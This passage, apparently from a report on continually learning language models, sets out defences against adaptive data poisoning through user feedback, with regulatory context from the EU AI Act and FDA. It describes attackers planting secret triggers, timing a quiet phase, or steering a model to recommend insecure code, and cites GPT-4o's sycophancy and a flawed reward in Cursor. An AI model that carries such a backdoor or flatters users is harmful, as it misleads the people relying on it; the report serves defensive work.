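The provider needs a test set that users cannot influence, whatever it does with their feedback. The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep test data away from the people developing the model and generally collect it at different sites from the training data. It also asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning too much about a test set through repeated use, and what controls they have against "malicious addition or deletion of data". For a chatbot, the equivalent would be questions and answers that staff or outside experts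 write and check without using user ratings.

This measure is well supported because it does not require guessing how an attacker behaves. But a test set detects only the problems it tests for. OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, and no ordinary test set contains an attacker's secret trigger.

### Monitoring a whole training run

A model can pass every comparison with its previous version and still become much worse. If a provider accepts any update that lowers accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points, 100 updates can lower it by 10 points. At one update every five hours, that takes about three weeks. Network attack detectors have failed similarly, learning to accept slightly more junk traffic every week.

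The FDA recommends comparing each modified device with both the last version and the original. In one of its hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable, so that it gives fewer false alarms. The retrained software's ability to detect real emergencies must stay within a fixed margin of the original's. US law also uses the original as the baseline for rival products. A manufacturer seeking clearance because its device is equivalent to one already on the market must compare it with the FDA-authorised version as it was before any changes made under a plan.

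A fixed reference eventually becomes outdated. A model trained in July should answer some questions differently from one trained in January, so the comparison works best for behaviour that should stay the same, such as refusing dangerous requests or keeping security checks in code. People should use trusted data to decide when to replace the reference, because replacing it automatically would bring back the problem of gradual drift.

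The support for using a fixed reference is strong for gradual changes that the tests can measure, but weak for hidden ones. For example, a comparison with the starting model would probably have missed the quiet phase of Pang and colleagues' attack.

To investigate adaptive poisoning, a provider needs records that link the data to the checkpoints. For each rating, it should store the account, the time, the model version that produced the answer, and the update that used the rating, if any. Investigators could then search for accounts that changed their ratings after testing a new release, and for ratings that depended on the state of the model.

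A large company can afford to keep the checkpoints. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of checkpoints saved every five hours would need about 350 terabytes. If someone discovers a bad behaviour at the end of the year, they can test a checkpoint from the middle, then keep halving the period in which the behaviour must have started. If the behaviour never disappeared after it first appeared, about 11 tests would find the first affected checkpoint out of 1,750, though the poisoning may have begun earlier.

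The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. Developers should rehearse the return, since a planned switch may take hours or fail because other software now depends on the new model. A useful rehearsal would include retraining the old version without the suspect data. OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o shows that a large provider can switch back in about a day, but there is no similar evidence for the retraining.

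### Deciding in advance when to stop

Under the FDA's recommendations, a manufacturer sets the criteria for accepting a change before making it. If the new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A rule like this makes it harder to dismiss a warning when other results look good, as OpenAI did when its testers said GPT-4o felt slightly off. The rule works only if the criteria cover such warnings.

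The criteria have to be stricter when releases are frequent. Suppose a test wrongly passes 1% of harmful updates, and an attacker produces one for every release. About one would pass every 50 years with half-yearly releases, and 17 or 18 every year with five-hourly releases. A test that wrongly rejects 1% of good updates would also stop the faster provider 17 or 18 times a year, and staff might start to ignore the test or loosen its limits.

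If an attacker deliberately causes a halt in training, the provider can limit the harm by continuing to serve the last sound version of the model and collecting feedback without training on it. This advice is a practical judgement and has not been tested.

### Judging a model that keeps changing

An evaluation covers one checkpoint. If an auditor takes a week to test a model that changes every five hours, the provider will have released more than 30 newer versions by the time the report is ready. The auditor can still get results that outlast a single version by checking the training process, for example by submitting harmless marked ratings to see whether the caps work, or by asking the provider to carry out a rollback.

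Auditors can also test a sample of stored versions. If 1% of a year's versions are faulty and the faults are scattered at random, testing 50 versions gives a 39% chance of finding one, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 tests. But faults in a model that keeps updating the same weights are more likely to last for many versions in a row. Testing one version a week would then find any fault that lasts at least a week, as long as the tests can detect it. Testing a few more versions at random would make it harder for anyone to time a fault to fall between the weekly tests.

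Reports that a system withstood "adaptive attacks" may use the phrase as Vassilev and colleagues do, to mean attacks that take account of the defences. An auditor should therefore ask what the attacker saw, when they saw it and whether they could change the poison afterwards.

### Rules for systems that go on learning

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The article applies to uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, and to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A general chatbot or coding assistant is not covered unless it falls into one of these groups.

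The article places feedback loops under robustness and poisoning under cybersecurity, but an adaptive attacker can combine the two. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise discusses feedback loops as a source of natural shifts in a model's data. A company could have one team checking for biased loops and another checking for intruders, while neither looks for users who steer the model through ordinary feedback.

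These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. They will cover systems released before those dates only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company's older system might stay outside the rules even if its weights change every day.

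According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the Act also requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements, after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. The 2026 amendments, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, replaced a different paragraph of Article 43 and did not change this rule.

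The EU did not postpone Article 43, and the Act's general starting date remains 2 August 2026, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI*. The rule on predetermined changes therefore already applies, but will have little practical effect until Article 15 and the other requirements apply. Its value will depend on how precisely providers describe the changes. If a provider writes only that a model "will learn from user feedback", the description could fit a poisoned model as well as a sound one. Limits on the model's total change from the original would be much more useful.

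A high-risk system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex. It must still meet the requirement on feedback loops separately. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release, which is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn, according to a recital in the Act. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans.

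The FDA's predetermined change control plans are more specific. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in 2022. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three parts as the 2024 edition.

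The FDA's 2024 edition covers both updates that people approve and updates that software makes automatically. The FDA recommends that manufacturers state how often they expect to update the device, from less than once a year to continuously. For automatic updates, it suggests setting boundaries on the permitted changes and discussing them with the agency early. It also recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, which suits a medical detector better than a chatbot with thousands of uses. The recommendations are not legally binding, but the FDA can make some of them conditions of authorisation.

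NIST, the US standards institute, describes the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues as voluntary guidance. The taxonomy gives developers and auditors a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences but sets no legal requirements for models. When it announced an earlier edition, NIST warned that developers had no foolproof defence against attacks such as poisoning.

The two EU articles and the FDA guidance set no maximum release frequency. For systems with more frequent releases, regulators could reasonably ask for stronger evidence, such as a limit on total drift and proof that a rollback works. A single maximum for every system would be hard to justify, because the evidence does not show at what release frequency an attacker watching the model becomes dangerous.

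### Whether accidents matter more than attackers

The best-documented failures in language models' feedback loops, GPT-4o's sycophancy and the flaws in Cursor's reward, were accidents rather than attacks. A mistake in the reward also affects far more of the training data than a few dishonest accounts can, so a developer with time for only one extra check could sensibly use it on the reward.

An attacker may still do more harm with less data by choosing a dangerous behaviour that appears too rarely for the provider to notice, such as recommending an insecure line of code to one company. Developers can act before settling this disagreement because several controls protect against both.

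| Measure | Against ordinary accidents | Against adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Test set that users cannot influence | Finds faults that the tests cover | Finds faults that the tests cover, but misses secret triggers |
| Comparison with a fixed reference | Finds gradual drift | Finds gradual drift, but may miss a hidden quiet phase |
| Records linking data to checkpoints | Help to find which change caused a fault | Can also reveal accounts that change tactics after a release |
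| Rehearsed rollback | Shortens the harm | Shortens the harm, but the attacker may return |
| Slower release | Gives more time for review, but delays feedback from real users | Gives the attacker fewer observations |
| Caps on accounts | Help little when many users share a preference | Make the attacker use more accounts or more time |
| Hidden random selection | Helps little | Makes it harder to learn which ratings worked |

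A developer with limited resources should start with the first four. They are useful even if no adaptive attacker appears, and they mostly take storage and staff time, with little loss of model accuracy. Caps and hidden selection become more worthwhile as user feedback gains influence over the model, or as a small group of users supplies more of it. But in a version of Composer tailored to an organisation with 20 programmers, a cap strict enough to contain a dishonest employee would also discard much of what the model could learn from the honest ones.
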